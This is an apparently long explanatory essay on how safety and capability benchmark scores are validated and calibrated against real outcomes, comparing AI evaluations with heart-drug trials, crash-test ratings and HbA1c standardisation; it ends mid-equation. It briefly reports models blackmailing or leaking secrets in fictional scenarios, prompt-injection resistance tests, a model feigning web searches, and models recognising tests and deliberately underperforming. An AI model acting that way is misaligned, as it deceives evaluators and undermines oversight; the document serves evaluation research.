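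The link doesn't seem to come from models that refuse everything. Among 17 models, AgentHarm scores were unrelated to how often a model refused harmless prompts. The two tests share part of their method because OpenAI models graded both, but the correlation was still 0.67 when a Google model graded the AgentHarm responses for refusals instead. Missing data are a bigger concern, because two models had no usable AgentHarm result. The correlation would stay above 0.45 whatever those two had scored, but the interval would include zero if both had scored 0.90.

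Wang and colleagues call all their analyses exploratory because they planned later stages after seeing earlier results. They also note that MMLU and GPQA measure knowledge, not skill with tools, so the adjustment may not remove all the effects of capability from the scores. The age of the models is another limit, and although a follow-up added newer ones, they were not tested on InjecAgent or AgentHarm. Wang and colleagues did test whether the models would blackmail someone or leak secrets in a fictional scenario. The correlation between knowledge and avoiding such behaviour was −0.44 for the original 21 models and −0.16 for the enlarged set of 40, but the difference could be due to chance.

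### The score for always answering "unsafe"

R-Judge's official score is not specificity but F1, which combines two quantities. Precision, P, is the share of a model's "unsafe" labels that are correct. Recall, R, is the share of unsafe records that it catches. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Consider a program that labels every record unsafe without reading it. It catches every unsafe record, so R = 1. Its labels are correct as often as records are unsafe, so P equals that proportion, p. Its score is therefore

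F1 = 2p / (1 + p).

In R-Judge, 301 of the 571 records are unsafe, so p = 0.527 and the program's F1 is 1.054 / 1.527 = 0.690. Wang and colleagues had valid R-Judge results for 21 models. Five of them scored between 0.30 and 0.57, below the program, although all five distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent. On a less balanced set, with 90% of the records unsafe, the program would score 0.947.

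The model o3-mini scored 0.702, barely above the program that flags every record as unsafe. It labelled 97% of the safe records correctly and caught about 55% of the unsafe ones. Someone who fears missed dangers far more than false alarms might prefer to flag everything, but then they wouldn't need a model to read the records. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, is 0.76 for o3-mini and 0.5 for the program. Specificity alone has the opposite flaw, because a program that labels everything safe scores 1.

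The choice of formula also affects whether R-Judge looks like a capability test. F1 correlated with MMLU at 0.76, but specificity, calculated from the same answers, correlated at only 0.16. The choice of formula does not explain the disagreement with AgentHarm, which correlated at −0.29 with F1 and −0.09 with balanced accuracy.

### When safety tests disagree

Campbell and Fiske list three possibilities when two measures of one trait fail to agree. Both measures may be inadequate, one of them may measure something else, or the trait may not be a single thing. For R-Judge and AgentHarm, the third seems likely even before looking at the data. A person can recognise fraud in someone else's accounts and still commit it, and a model that spots unsafe behaviour in a record may still behave that way itself. Wang and colleagues did not expect the benchmarks to agree and do not treat the disagreement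 as a fault in any of them, but it is a problem for anyone who reports one of these scores as "safety".

A second test of each narrower attribute would help distinguish these possibilities. InjecAgent and AgentDojo both measure resistance to planted instructions. If they ranked several dozen models similarly, and both rankings differed from AgentHarm's, "safety" would cover at least two attributes. If their rankings differed from each other, at least one would be a poor measure of resistance to planted instructions, or that resistance would depend on the kind of attack. Only five models have AgentDojo scores, which is too few to tell which of these is true.

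Training experiments could provide stronger evidence than correlations. Researchers could train a copy of a model to ignore planted instructions. The copy's scores on both injection tests should then improve, even if its AgentHarm score stays the same. If only its InjecAgent score improved, the copy would probably have learned to recognise the form of that test's attacks.

Evaluators can check individual models by reading their transcripts. If Llama-3.1-8B attempted AgentHarm's tasks and failed, its first-place ranking is an error in the test, and easier versions of the tasks should lower its score. If it refused them, the score is sound, and the model is good at one part of safety and bad at others. Where two tests of the same narrow attribute still disagree after these checks, evaluators have to find out which better predicts what models do in actual use.

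## Calibration against outcomes

Calibration against outcomes means finding the rate or size of a real outcome, such as an agent leaking customer data at work, that goes with each value of a score. Without this, someone who learns that a model scored 80 on a leakage test doesn't know whether to expect one leak a year or one a day.

### Fitting scores to outcomes

The evaluator chooses an outcome, collects scores for a set of models, and records how often the outcome occurs when each model is used. She fits a curve to these pairs of numbers, then tests it by predicting outcomes for models left out of the fit. A close fit alone is weak evidence that scores predict the outcome, because a flexible enough curve will pass close to any set of past results.

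If the outcome either happens or doesn't, statisticians often fit

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + βs,

where s is the score and p is the probability of the outcome. Suppose the evaluator finds that α is 1 and β is −0.05 for leaks per task. A model that scores 60 should then leak data in 12% of tasks, one that scores 80 in 4.7%, and one that scores 100 in 1.8%. On this curve, even a perfect score does not mean that there will be no leaks.

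A score can rank models correctly and still predict the wrong rates. Suppose an evaluator predicts leaks in 1%, 2% and 4% of tasks for three models, and the real rates are 5%, 10% and 20%. A buyer who picked the model with the best score still gets the one that leaks least, but a company that planned for leaks in 1% of tasks has five times as many. Once someone has measured this error, it is easy to correct by multiplying the predictions by five.

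It is harder to predict what happens when someone deliberately changes the score. Models that explain their refusals at length might leak less data because developers who train for long explanations also train against leaks. Explanation length would then predict leaks well across existing models, but training a model only to write longer explanations would not make it leak less.

### Drugs that improved the measure and killed patients

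Many doctors made this mistake in the 1980s. People who have frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so these doctors prescribed drugs to suppress the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. The investigators first gave patients the drugs openly to find out whose irregular beats the drugs suppressed. Those who responded well then randomly received either a drug that had suppressed their irregular beats or a placebo.

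Two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, more than doubled the risk of death. Over an average follow-up of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients assigned to them died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 patients on matching placebos (3.5%). The investigators stopped this part of the trial in 1989.

Irregular heartbeats predict death, and the drugs suppressed them. But the drugs could also trigger more dangerous rhythms, which a count of irregular beats did not show. Doctors had correctly predicted which patients were in danger, but they wrongly inferred that lowering the count would help those patients.

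In the same year, the statistician Ross Prentice published a criterion for surrogate endpoints, which are measures that a trial uses in place of the outcome of interest. He required that a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. His main condition for this is

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S),

where T is the true outcome, S is the surrogate and Z is the treatment. Once we know a patient's value on the surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient received should tell us nothing more about the outcome. The surrogate must also carry some information about the outcome, since otherwise a random number would qualify.

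For example, suppose that 10% of untreated patients with frequent irregular beats die, compared with 4% of those with few. If Prentice's condition holds, a drug that moves every patient from the first group to the second should reduce the death rate from 10% to 4%. If 12% of treated patients with few irregular beats die, the drug must affect survival in some way that the surrogate doesn't capture.

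The condition is difficult to verify. Researchers need data on the true outcome under treatment, which they hoped to avoid collecting. A trial that finds no remaining effect of treatment may be too small to detect one. A surrogate that works for one drug may also fail for another that acts differently, so statisticians now often compare many trials to see whether larger effects on the surrogate go with larger effects on the outcome.

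In AI, the treatment could be a training method, the surrogate a benchmark score, and the outcome misbehaviour in use. If the score is a valid surrogate, two models with the same score should misbehave equally often, however they were trained. This is doubtful if only one developer trained on prompts that closely resemble the benchmark.

### Crash-test stars and injuries on the road

Car safety ratings have been checked more thoroughly. Euro NCAP, a European testing programme, crashes new cars under fixed conditions and gives them up to five stars. In 2010, the Swedish researchers Anders Kullgren, Anders Lie and Claes Tingvall compared the stars with injuries in real crashes.

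They could not simply count injuries per car, because people drive different cars in different places and at different speeds. They used crashes between two cars instead. If x₁ is the number of crashes in which both drivers were injured, x₂ the number in which only the driver of the rated car was, and x₃ the number in which only the other driver was, the relative risk is

R = (x₁ + x₂) / (x₁ + x₃).

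With 40 crashes of the first kind, 60 of the second and 85 of the third, R would be 100/125, or 0.8. Drivers of the rated car would have a 20% lower risk than drivers of the cars they hit. Each comparison is between two drivers in the same collision, so differences in crash severity largely cancel out.

| Outcome | Reduction in risk, five stars compared with two | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
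| Any injury | 10% | 2.5 |
| Serious or fatal injury | 23% | 8 |
| Fatal injury | 68% | 32 |

The stars seem to predict deaths much better than injuries in general, though deaths are rare, so the estimate for them could be anywhere from 36% to 100%. Lie and Tingvall found a similar pattern in 2002. Cars with three or four stars had about 30% less risk of serious or fatal injury than cars with two stars or no rating, but the risk of minor injury did not clearly differ. In the United States, the government researcher Charles Kahane reported in 1994 that when a car with a good crash-test score hit one with a poor score head-on, the belted driver of the higher-scoring car was 20 to 25% less likely to die.

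Researchers have to adjust for weight, because when a 1,200 kg car hits an 1,800 kg car head-on, the lighter one changes speed by one and a half times as much, which puts its driver in more danger whatever its rating. The pairing also doesn't control for differences between the drivers, such as age or seat belt use, and cars with more stars tend to be newer.

María Seguí-Gómez and colleagues (2007) used detailed British crash investigations to compare Euro NCAP's scores for individual parts of the body with injuries to the same parts. After adjusting for seat belts, relative weight and impact speed, they found a significant relation only for the pelvis and legs in frontal crashes. Their sample may have been too small to detect other relations, or the overall star rating may be sounder than its component scores. In both cases, evidence for the overall rating does not validate a component score,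 such as the one for chest protection.

Even a well-validated star rating describes only what happens in a crash. A driver's yearly risk of death also depends on how often she crashes, so a five-star car with bad brakes could be more dangerous than its rating suggests.

### Do commonsense tests predict related tasks?

AI evaluators have few outcomes as clear as a road death, so they often use performance on a more realistic task instead. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (August 2026, not the LiveMCPBench paper with the same short title), Ine Gevers and Walter Daelemans tested 23 open models from six families on four popular common-sense benchmarks and on eight tasks that should require common sense, such as recognising sarcasm or tracking a character's false beliefs.

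The benchmarks were a poor guide to choosing a model. A model's rank on a benchmark differed from its rank on a task by six places on average, and typically only about one of the top three models on a benchmark was also in the top three on a task. The benchmarks did correlate with some tasks, though the models' general ability could explain this. The correlations were clearest for the test of false beliefs and TRIP, which concerns whether the events in a story are physically possible.

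Gevers and Daelemans therefore adjusted for model size, model family and three benchmarks that don't test common sense. No correlation remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. But with 23 models and so many adjustments, the analysis could easily have missed a real relation.

They also tried predicting new cases, fitting a formula to five families of models and using it to predict the sixth. They measured success by

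R² = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − mean)²,

which is 1 for perfect predictions and falls below 0 if it would have been better to guess the average every time. For accuracy on false beliefs, predictions from model size and the three other benchmarks had an R² of −0.28. Adding the commonsense scores raised it to 0.48. On TRIP it rose from 0.04 to 0.45. The commonsense scores did not produce a positive R² for sarcasm or for a test of emotions and intentions, and for some other tasks they helped on one way of scoring but not on another.

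The gains for false beliefs and TRIP are useful for prediction, but they are weak evidence that the benchmarks measure common sense specifically. Two of the three control benchmarks contain difficult mathematics and graduate-level science, which the smallest models probably answer little better than chance, so the commonsense tests may have been a better measure of general ability among weak models. If each benchmark measured its own kind of common sense, it should predict related tasks best, but overall the matched pairs correlated less strongly than the mismatched ones.

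Revising the benchmarks did not make their scores better predictors either. Gevers and Daelemans included a version of each benchmark with faulty questions removed or rephrased. WinoGrande, which tests understanding of what pronouns refer to, had a correlation of 0.88 with the false-belief task, but the correlation for its revised version was only 0.35.

The eight tasks are small multiple-choice tests. The one on emotions and intentions has only 31 questions, so a model's score on it could easily be off by 9 points by chance, and no benchmark can predict chance errors. A benchmark's agreement with these tasks is evidence that it predicts other test scores, not that it predicts how well a model serves its users. Task success and resistance to jailbreaks, the stand-in outcomes in the agent-safety audit by Wang and colleagues, have the same limitation.

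### Code that passes the tests

Software has a more natural outcome, which is whether the people responsible for a program would accept a change to it. SWE-bench Verified, for years one of the most widely quoted coding benchmarks, gives an AI agent real problems from open-source projects and runs automated tests on its solutions. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares the test results with the judgement of the projects' own maintainers. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to the code.)

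According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 contributions written by AI. After adjusting for noise in the maintainers' decisions, METR found that they would have rejected roughly half of the contributions that passed the automated tests. At that rate, a model that scores 60% on the benchmark would produce acceptable code for about 30% of the problems.

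SWE-bench may still rank models correctly despite this. If maintainers rejected half of every model's passing solutions, the ranking would stay the same and only the rates would need correcting. But if one model's solutions passed 60% of the time and maintainers accepted a third of the passing solutions, while another's passed 50% of the time and maintainers accepted two-thirds, the second model would be the better choice.

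The rejection rate also depends on how people use the agents. A human programmer whose change is rejected normally gets comments and tries again, but these agents had a single attempt, so METR does not interpret the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do. The one-half figure is most relevant to someone who plans to use the code without giving the agent feedback. It comes from agents released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and newer ones may write more acceptable code.

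### Novices in a biology laboratory

Safety evaluators worry that AI could help untrained people make biological weapons. They cannot test this directly, so they often use written questions about laboratory work. Models do very well on these. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures.

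*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models help people in a real laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet and AI models (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Participants worked on their own for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in mid-2025. The main outcome was whether they completed a core sequence of three tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) that stand in for steps in making a dangerous virus. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

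*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave novices written and computer-based tasks with models of the same generation. The table compares some of the results.

| Measure | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (written) | 27.7% | 5.1% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (written) | 41.3% | 10.4% |
| Growing cells (laboratory) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
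| Core sequence (laboratory) | 5.2% | 6.6% |

AI raised novices' scores on the written virology test more than fivefold, but in the laboratory, four people with AI completed the core sequence, compared with five without it.

Written scores are a surrogate, and they probably fail Prentice's condition. Experts without AI scored 22.2% on the virology test, lower than novices with AI. If the score captured everything that matters for laboratory work, those novices should also do better than virologists at the bench, which nobody would expect. AI can supply a written answer directly, but a novice still has to keep the cells free of contamination. Hong and colleagues report that both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show techniques that are hard to describe.

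The trial does not rule out that AI made a difference. So few people finished the core sequence that the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without, a ratio of about 2.1. The interval includes that ratio, even though the success rates were far lower than expected. Experts and experienced forecasters had also been too optimistic, predicting 27% and 12%.

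Other results favour AI slightly. People with AI grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and for 21 of the 22 steps tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. A statistical model pooling all the tasks estimates a 1.42-fold improvement on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but a modest benefit seems more likely than none.

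Differences between the two studies also make a direct comparison rough. Only ten people, none with a scientific background, took the written tests in the study by Zhang and colleagues. AI did not help on every computer-based task either. In a long exercise on designing a virology experiment, people with AI scored 53.4% and people without it scored 58.2%, possibly because everyone had received the key research paper.

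Calibrating the written tests would take several such trials, because one trial estimates how much help only one generation of models gave. To learn how much more help comes with a higher score, researchers would have to repeat the trial with models that score differently, and with enough participants to detect a difference.

### Comparing forecasts with behaviour after release

Developers are in the best position to check predictions about misbehaviour, because they have records of real conversations. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described a method called production evaluations, in which they take users' conversations with earlier models, remove identifying details, delete the last reply and have a new model write a replacement. The share of unwanted replies gives a predicted rate, which the developer can compare with the rate in real conversations after release. The researchers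 used this method to study a fault in GPT-5.1 that few people would have thought to write a test for. The model sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information.

Comparing predictions with observed outcomes can check both ranking and rates. Suppose a developer predicts 20 invented citations and 5 false claims of having run a program per 100,000 replies, then observes 60 and 15. The order is right, but both predicted rates are a third of the observed ones. The predictions may be low because new users ask for different things than earlier users did, or because problems build up over long conversations, which a test of one reply at a time would miss. If the same language model classifies replies before and after release, its errors affect both the predicted and the observed rates.

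Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how models perform in tests before release and in the real world. In one study they cite, researchers retrained language models to sound warmer. The warm models made errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice 10 to 30 percentage points more often, yet scored about as well on benchmarks as the models that had not become less reliable. In another, medical models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. The first study is better evidence against the benchmarks because the scores didn't reflect a large difference between models. The second shows only that good scores don't rule out bad answers.

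### How often the request arrives

A model's failure rate on a benchmark is like a car's risk of injury in a crash. To estimate how much harmful output people will get from a model, we also need to know how often they make the harmful request. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, propose multiplying the two:

exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence,

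where prevalence is the share of all requests that fall into the category. They take prevalence from WildChat, a public collection of about a million real exchanges with chatbots. Suppose a model refuses 90% of requests in each of four categories and receives a million requests in total.

| Category | Prevalence | Requests | Requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.05% | 500 | 50 |
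| Hate and toxicity | 0.14% | 1,400 | 140 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.79% | 7,900 | 790 |
| Sexual content | 5.93% | 59,300 | 5,930 |

The refusal rates are identical, but the model responds to over a hundred times as many sexual requests as requests about self-harm. Real models show the same effect. In the data Yu and colleagues use, GPT-4o refused 50.0% of sexual requests and 48.9% of those about violence and extremism, but the resulting exposures were 2.97% and 0.40%.

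Yu and colleagues write that the weighting preserves the ranking of models. It does so within a category, where it multiplies every model's failure rate by the same number, but it can change the ranking on a total. On a plain average of the four categories, Claude 3 Opus refused more requests than the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 (85.1% to 82.9%), but it refused fewer of the requests for sexual content (68.8% to 80.2%). The four exposures add up to 2.0% of all requests for Opus and 1.4% for Llama, which reverses the order.

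Opus's higher exposure does not show that it was less safe. Most of the extra exposure is sexual content, much of which may be fiction that adults asked for, while a single useful answer about a weapon could matter more than thousands of such replies. Estimating harm requires multiplying exposure by severity, and people disagree far more about severity than about counts. The formula also assumes that the benchmark's requests are about as hard to refuse as real requests in the same category, but benchmark writers often choose especially harmful or devious ones. WildChat's users are also not typical of all chatbot users.

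Yu and colleagues work through one case where severity can be measured in dollars. They imagine a chatbot with 1,000 daily users who each make ten requests a day, or 3.65 million a year. They assume that 1% of these requests are attempts to get copyrighted text with a jailbreak, that 0.6% of the attempts succeed, and that 0.2% of the successes lead to a lawsuit. This comes to 0.44 lawsuits a year. At a typical award of about $31,600, the expected cost is roughly $14,000 a year, which they round to the nearest power of ten, $10,000.

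That estimate is probably too low, even if its other assumptions are right. The $31,600 is the middle of the awards on a logarithmic scale, and a few huge awards raise the average far above it. If the awards follow the log-normal distribution that Yu and colleagues use, the average is about thirteen times higher and the expected cost is closer to $180,000. Typical cases can be a bad guide to total harm when a few extreme cases account for most of it.

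How many people use a model affects its exposure too. Yu and colleagues also built a small benchmark of how chatbots respond to American teenagers in mental health crises. In scenarios about a suicide attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave responses rated below "good" 12.5% of the time. But the estimated potential for harm was about 14 times greater for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the researchers assume that it has about 20 times as many of these conversations. Per conversation, its estimate is actually lower. A regulator who wants to know where improvement would help most people should look at the total, whereas a parent choosing between the two chatbots should look at the rate per conversation. (Yu and colleagues stress that these are illustrative estimates, not counts of harm.)

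Few safety benchmarks provide the information needed for such calculations. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 of them and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on the share of responses that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish degrees of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. They also found that 81% of the benchmarks test only for risks their creators had already specified, and 68% test single exchanges rather than whole conversations. They classified the benchmarks by hand and describe the counts as indicative, but a few classification errors could not explain such a large shortage of information about severity.

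### Harms too rare to count

The worst outcomes are hard to use for calibration because there are, fortunately, so few of them. Suppose a model fails with probability p on each of n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper 95% confidence bound of about

p ≈ 3 / n,

since −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. A model that refuses all 398 of the HarmBench prompts in the audit by Stewart and colleagues could therefore still fail on up to 0.75% of similar prompts. If it received 100,000 such requests a month, that would be 750 failures. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a million requests, an evaluator would need about three million trials without a failure.

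Even this bound is optimistic, because it assumes that the test requests are a random sample of the real ones and that the trials are independent. Three million rewordings of the same few questions would not be independent trials. People who want to misuse a model also keep trying until something works, so they may find the rare failure much sooner than ordinary users would.

Evaluators can count milder and more frequent events instead, as road safety researchers do when they study serious injuries along with deaths. Attempts to leak data, for example, are more common than leaks that ruin a company. But the milder event is a surrogate for the severe one, and as in CAST, reducing the surrogate may not reduce the severe outcome. A change in training might reduce careless leaks, which are common, without affecting deliberate ones.

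### Calibrations that expire

AI developers often replace a model within months, before anyone has enough outcomes to judge its scores, whereas a car stays on the road for many years, which gives researchers time to collect crash data. Two new models came out during the eight weeks of the biology trial, and Hong and colleagues published their results half a year after it ended. Evaluators therefore have to assume that the relation they found between scores and outcomes for old models holds for new ones. The best available check is to predict each new generation from the previous ones and record the errors, similar to how Gevers and Daelemans predicted each family of models from the others.

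Safeguards also make it harder to compare test results with outcomes. In 2025, several companies released models with extra protections because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. If no attacks follow, the tests may have been wrong about the danger, or the protections may have worked. Suppose a model would answer 100 dangerous requests a month and a filter blocks 95 of the answers. Someone who counts only the five that reach users will conclude that the test greatly exaggerated the risk. The developer can avoid this mistake by recording what the filter blocked. Hong and colleagues avoided it by using models without safety filters.

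Models may also behave differently when someone is testing them. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and that in some experiments models deliberately did worse on tests of their abilities. A calibration based on older models that could not do this would then make newer ones look safer than they are. In a similar case, American regulators announced in 2015 that Volkswagen had installed software that detected official emissions tests, and that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides in normal driving. Researchers had noticed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. Comparing an AI model's test results with records of its real use could expose a similar discrepancy.

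### Which outcome counts?

Calibration works best when people agree on the outcome. HbA1c can be calibrated against blindness and kidney failure, which nobody disputes are bad for people with diabetes. In AI safety, choosing an outcome brings back the disagreements about definition that made the score hard to validate. A company might count only leaks that lead to a complaint, while a privacy regulator might count every leak, noticed or not. The same benchmark could predict one of these counts well and the other badly.

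The choice of outcome matters even for crash tests. Five-star cars are 68% safer than two-star cars if the outcome is death, but 10% safer if it is any injury. Both figures compare the same star ratings in the same kinds of crashes, so a buyer has to decide which harm she wants to avoid before she can use either figure to judge how much an extra star is worth.

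## A case from medicine: glycated haemoglobin

Diabetes damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over many years, so doctors need a measure that predicts the damage long before it appears. A single blood sugar reading is not much use for this because blood sugar changes with every meal. But glucose in the blood sticks to haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells, forming glycated haemoglobin. A red cell normally lives for about 120 days, so the share of haemoglobin that is glycated reflects average blood sugar over the past two or three months. The form doctors usually report is HbA1c.

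### One name for several mixtures

Glucose can attach to haemoglobin at more than one site, and early assays did not all count the same molecules. Weykamp's review *HbA1c* describes the main methods. Ion-exchange chromatography separates molecules by electric charge, and older versions also counted some other altered forms of haemoglobin with almost the same charge as HbA1c. Affinity chromatography captures haemoglobin with glucose attached at any site. About half of what it captures has the glucose at sites other than the one that defines HbA1c, so without a correction it would report about 10% where a more specific method reports 5%.

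In 1993, only half of American laboratories reported their results as HbA1c or an equivalent, according to Little in *Glycated Hemoglobin Standardization*. An article in the trade magazine MLO, *Hemoglobin A1c testing and diabetes management*, gives the spread of results on one blood sample as "±4-8.1 percent", which probably means that they ranged from 4% to 8.1%. By today's standards, 4% would suggest a healthy person and 8.1% a patient who needs stronger treatment.

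Laboratories first tried to fix this with a "universal calibrator", a reference material that they would all measure and adjust their results to. It worked for some methods but not others. NGSP's *Background* explains that processing blood into a calibrator can make it behave differently from patients' blood in some assays, so the calibrator was not commutable.

### The trial that gave the numbers a meaning

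Until 1993 it was also unclear how much a lower HbA1c would help a patient. The Diabetes Control and Complications Trial (DCCT) enrolled 1,441 people with type 1 diabetes. At the start, 726 had no retinopathy (damage to the retina) and 715 had a mild form. The researchers randomly assigned them to conventional treatment, with one or two insulin injections a day, or to intensive treatment, with frequent blood sugar tests and either an insulin pump or at least three injections a day. They followed the patients for 6.5 years on average. Median HbA1c was 7.3% with intensive treatment and 9.1% with conventional treatment.

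*The effect of intensive treatment of diabetes on the development and progression* (1993) reports these reductions in risk.

| Complication | Reduction with intensive treatment | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| New retinopathy (patients with none at the start) | 76% | 62 to 85% |
| Worsening of mild retinopathy | 54% | 39 to 66% |
| Early sign of kidney damage (some protein in the urine) | 39% | 21 to 52% |
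| Later sign of kidney damage (more protein in the urine) | 54% | 19 to 74% |
| Nerve damage | 60% | 38 to 74% |

The researchers randomised treatments, not HbA1c values, so the trial shows only that intensive treatment as a whole prevented complications. But the risk of complications also closely followed patients' HbA1c, and it is hard to see why extra injections would protect the retina except by lowering blood sugar.

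Intensive treatment also made severe hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar, two to three times as common. HbA1c is a poor guide to this danger because it reflects average blood sugar. A patient whose blood sugar swings between very high and very low can have the same HbA1c as one whose blood sugar is steady.

The trial gave doctors a reason to aim for about 7%, but only as the DCCT's own laboratory measured it. If a hospital's assay read one percentage point higher, a patient whom the DCCT laboratory would have measured at 7.3% would get a result of 8.3%. Her doctor might then increase her insulin, raising her risk of hypoglycaemia, even though her glucose control already matched that of the trial's intensive group.

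### Copying one laboratory's method

In April 1993 the American Association for Clinical Chemistry set up a subcommittee to make results comparable. Researchers were still using the DCCT's assay in a long-term follow-up study, so the subcommittee recommended it as an interim reference while chemists looked for a better one. The National Glycohemoglobin Standardization Program, now called NGSP, began standardizing results in 1996.

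According to NGSP, a central laboratory sets the calibration using the same ion-exchange method as the trial, and a network of other laboratories checks its results against the central laboratory's. Laboratories in the network and manufacturers of commercial assays then test the same samples of fresh blood, which avoids the problem with the universal calibrator. Each manufacturer adjusts its assay until its results match the network's.

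Weykamp calls the choice of the DCCT method arbitrary, and the method is not specific to one molecule. But doctors wanted to know where their patients would have stood in the trial, so other assays only had to reproduce the trial's numbers. Affinity chromatography can do this even though it also counts haemoglobin with glucose attached at other sites, because the amount of glucose at those sites is proportional to HbA1c and a correction can allow for it.

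The correction fails in blood where the proportions are unusual. Some adults have a lot of fetal haemoglobin, a form that normally almost disappears after infancy. By Weykamp's figures, each 1% of fetal haemoglobin lowers the result by 1% of its value in an antibody-based assay and by 0.7% in affinity chromatography. If a patient has 20% fetal haemoglobin and the result would otherwise be 8.0%, the antibody-based assay gives 6.4% and affinity chromatography gives 6.9%, although the two methods may agree perfectly on most people's blood.

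Agreement on ordinary samples improved greatly. Little reports that by the end of 2002, 98% of laboratories gave results as HbA1c or an equivalent. For most certified methods, the coefficient of variation between laboratories (the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean) was below 5%. In the College of American Pathologists' *2021 hemoglobin a1c results* (2021), method averages ranged from 5.91% to 6.19% on a sample with a target of 6.13%. In a 2026 survey, NGSP found a coefficient of variation of 2.5% to 2.7% across all methods and laboratories.

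At an HbA1c of 7%, a coefficient of variation of 2.6% corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.18 percentage points. Results from two laboratories should then differ by less than about half a point 95% of the time. This agreement is just about good enough, since clinicians usually treat a change of half a point between visits as a real change in the patient.

This margin of error is less acceptable for diagnosis. The College accepts any result within 6% of the target, which for the 2021 sample meant 5.7% to 6.5%. Weykamp gives values below 5.8% as low risk and values above 6.4% as a sign of diabetes, so two laboratories could both pass the survey and give the same person opposite answers. Since January 2025, the legal limit in the United States has been 8%, although NGSP (2026) notes that laboratories accredited by the College must still show that they can meet the 6% limit.

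Japan and Sweden ran similar programmes, but each chose its own reference method. The conversion equations in NGSP's *IFCC Standardization of HbA1c* give 6.6% on the Japanese scale and 6.1% on the Swedish scale for a blood sample that measures 7.0% on the American scale. As with Regnault's different types of thermometer, comparing the readings could not show which scale was right.

### Defining the molecule afterwards

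To settle this, the International Federation of Clinical Chemistry (IFCC) formed a working group in 1995, which precisely defined HbA1c as haemoglobin with glucose irreversibly attached to the amino acid valine at the start of one or both of its beta chains. Glucose attached at other sites does not affect whether a molecule counts as HbA1c.

The group then purified both HbA1c and haemoglobin with no glucose attached, and mixed the two in known proportions, as a chemist might weigh lead into pure water. They used these mixtures to calibrate two methods, which NGSP's account of the IFCC reference system describes. In both, an enzyme cuts the haemoglobin into fragments, and the laboratory measures how many of the fragments from the start of the beta chain carry glucose. The IFCC approved the methods in July 2001.

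The pure mixtures calibrate only these reference methods. The IFCC's laboratories measure pools of whole blood, and manufacturers use those pools to calibrate hospital assays. A calibrator that resembles patients' blood is less likely to fail in the way the universal calibrator did.

The new values were lower, mostly by 1.5 to 2 percentage points, because the reference methods left out molecules that the DCCT method had counted. This could have caused dangerous confusion. A patient who had been told to stay near 7% might see a result of 6% and relax, although on the old scale it would have been 7.6%. In 2007 the IFCC recommended different units, millimoles of HbA1c per mole of haemoglobin (mmol/mol), so that nobody would mistake one scale for the other. By measuring the same blood in both networks, the two organisations worked out an equation to link them:

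NGSP (%) = 0.09148 × IFCC (mmol/mol) + 2.152.

For a result of 53 mmol/mol, the first term is 4.848, and adding 2.152 gives 7.0%. Since 53 mmol/mol is 5.3% of the haemoglobin, the older scale reads 1.7 percentage points higher for this patient.

Because of the constant of 2.152, the same change in HbA1c is also a different percentage change on each scale. A patient who goes from 12% to 6% on the NGSP scale seems to have halved her HbA1c, but on the IFCC scale she has gone from 108 to 42 mmol/mol, a fall of 61%.

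The equation let doctors keep using the evidence from the DCCT. Without it, they could not have related a result of 53 mmol/mol to a patient's risk of eye damage, even though the result gave an exact amount of a well-defined molecule. NGSP's news archive records an international consensus that the IFCC system is the only valid anchor for standardisation and that laboratories should report both units. In practice, each country decides which units to report, and the United States has kept percentages.

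HbA1c was therefore clinically useful by 1993, and laboratories began standardising their results in 1996, but there was no approved way to measure the exactly defined molecule until 2001. Waiting for the definition would have left patients with results that could not be compared for several more years. Standardising first worked partly because the trial's assay was still in use, so chemists could measure the same blood by the old and new methods. The definition was still useful, because the American scale had depended on a few laboratories keeping an old method stable, with no outside check against all of them drifting together. The two networks now compare samples twice a year.

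Defining the molecule did not settle how well it stands for average blood sugar. A study of 507 people, with and without diabetes, compared HbA1c with frequent glucose measurements and found

average glucose (mg/dL) = 28.7 × HbA1c (%) − 46.7,

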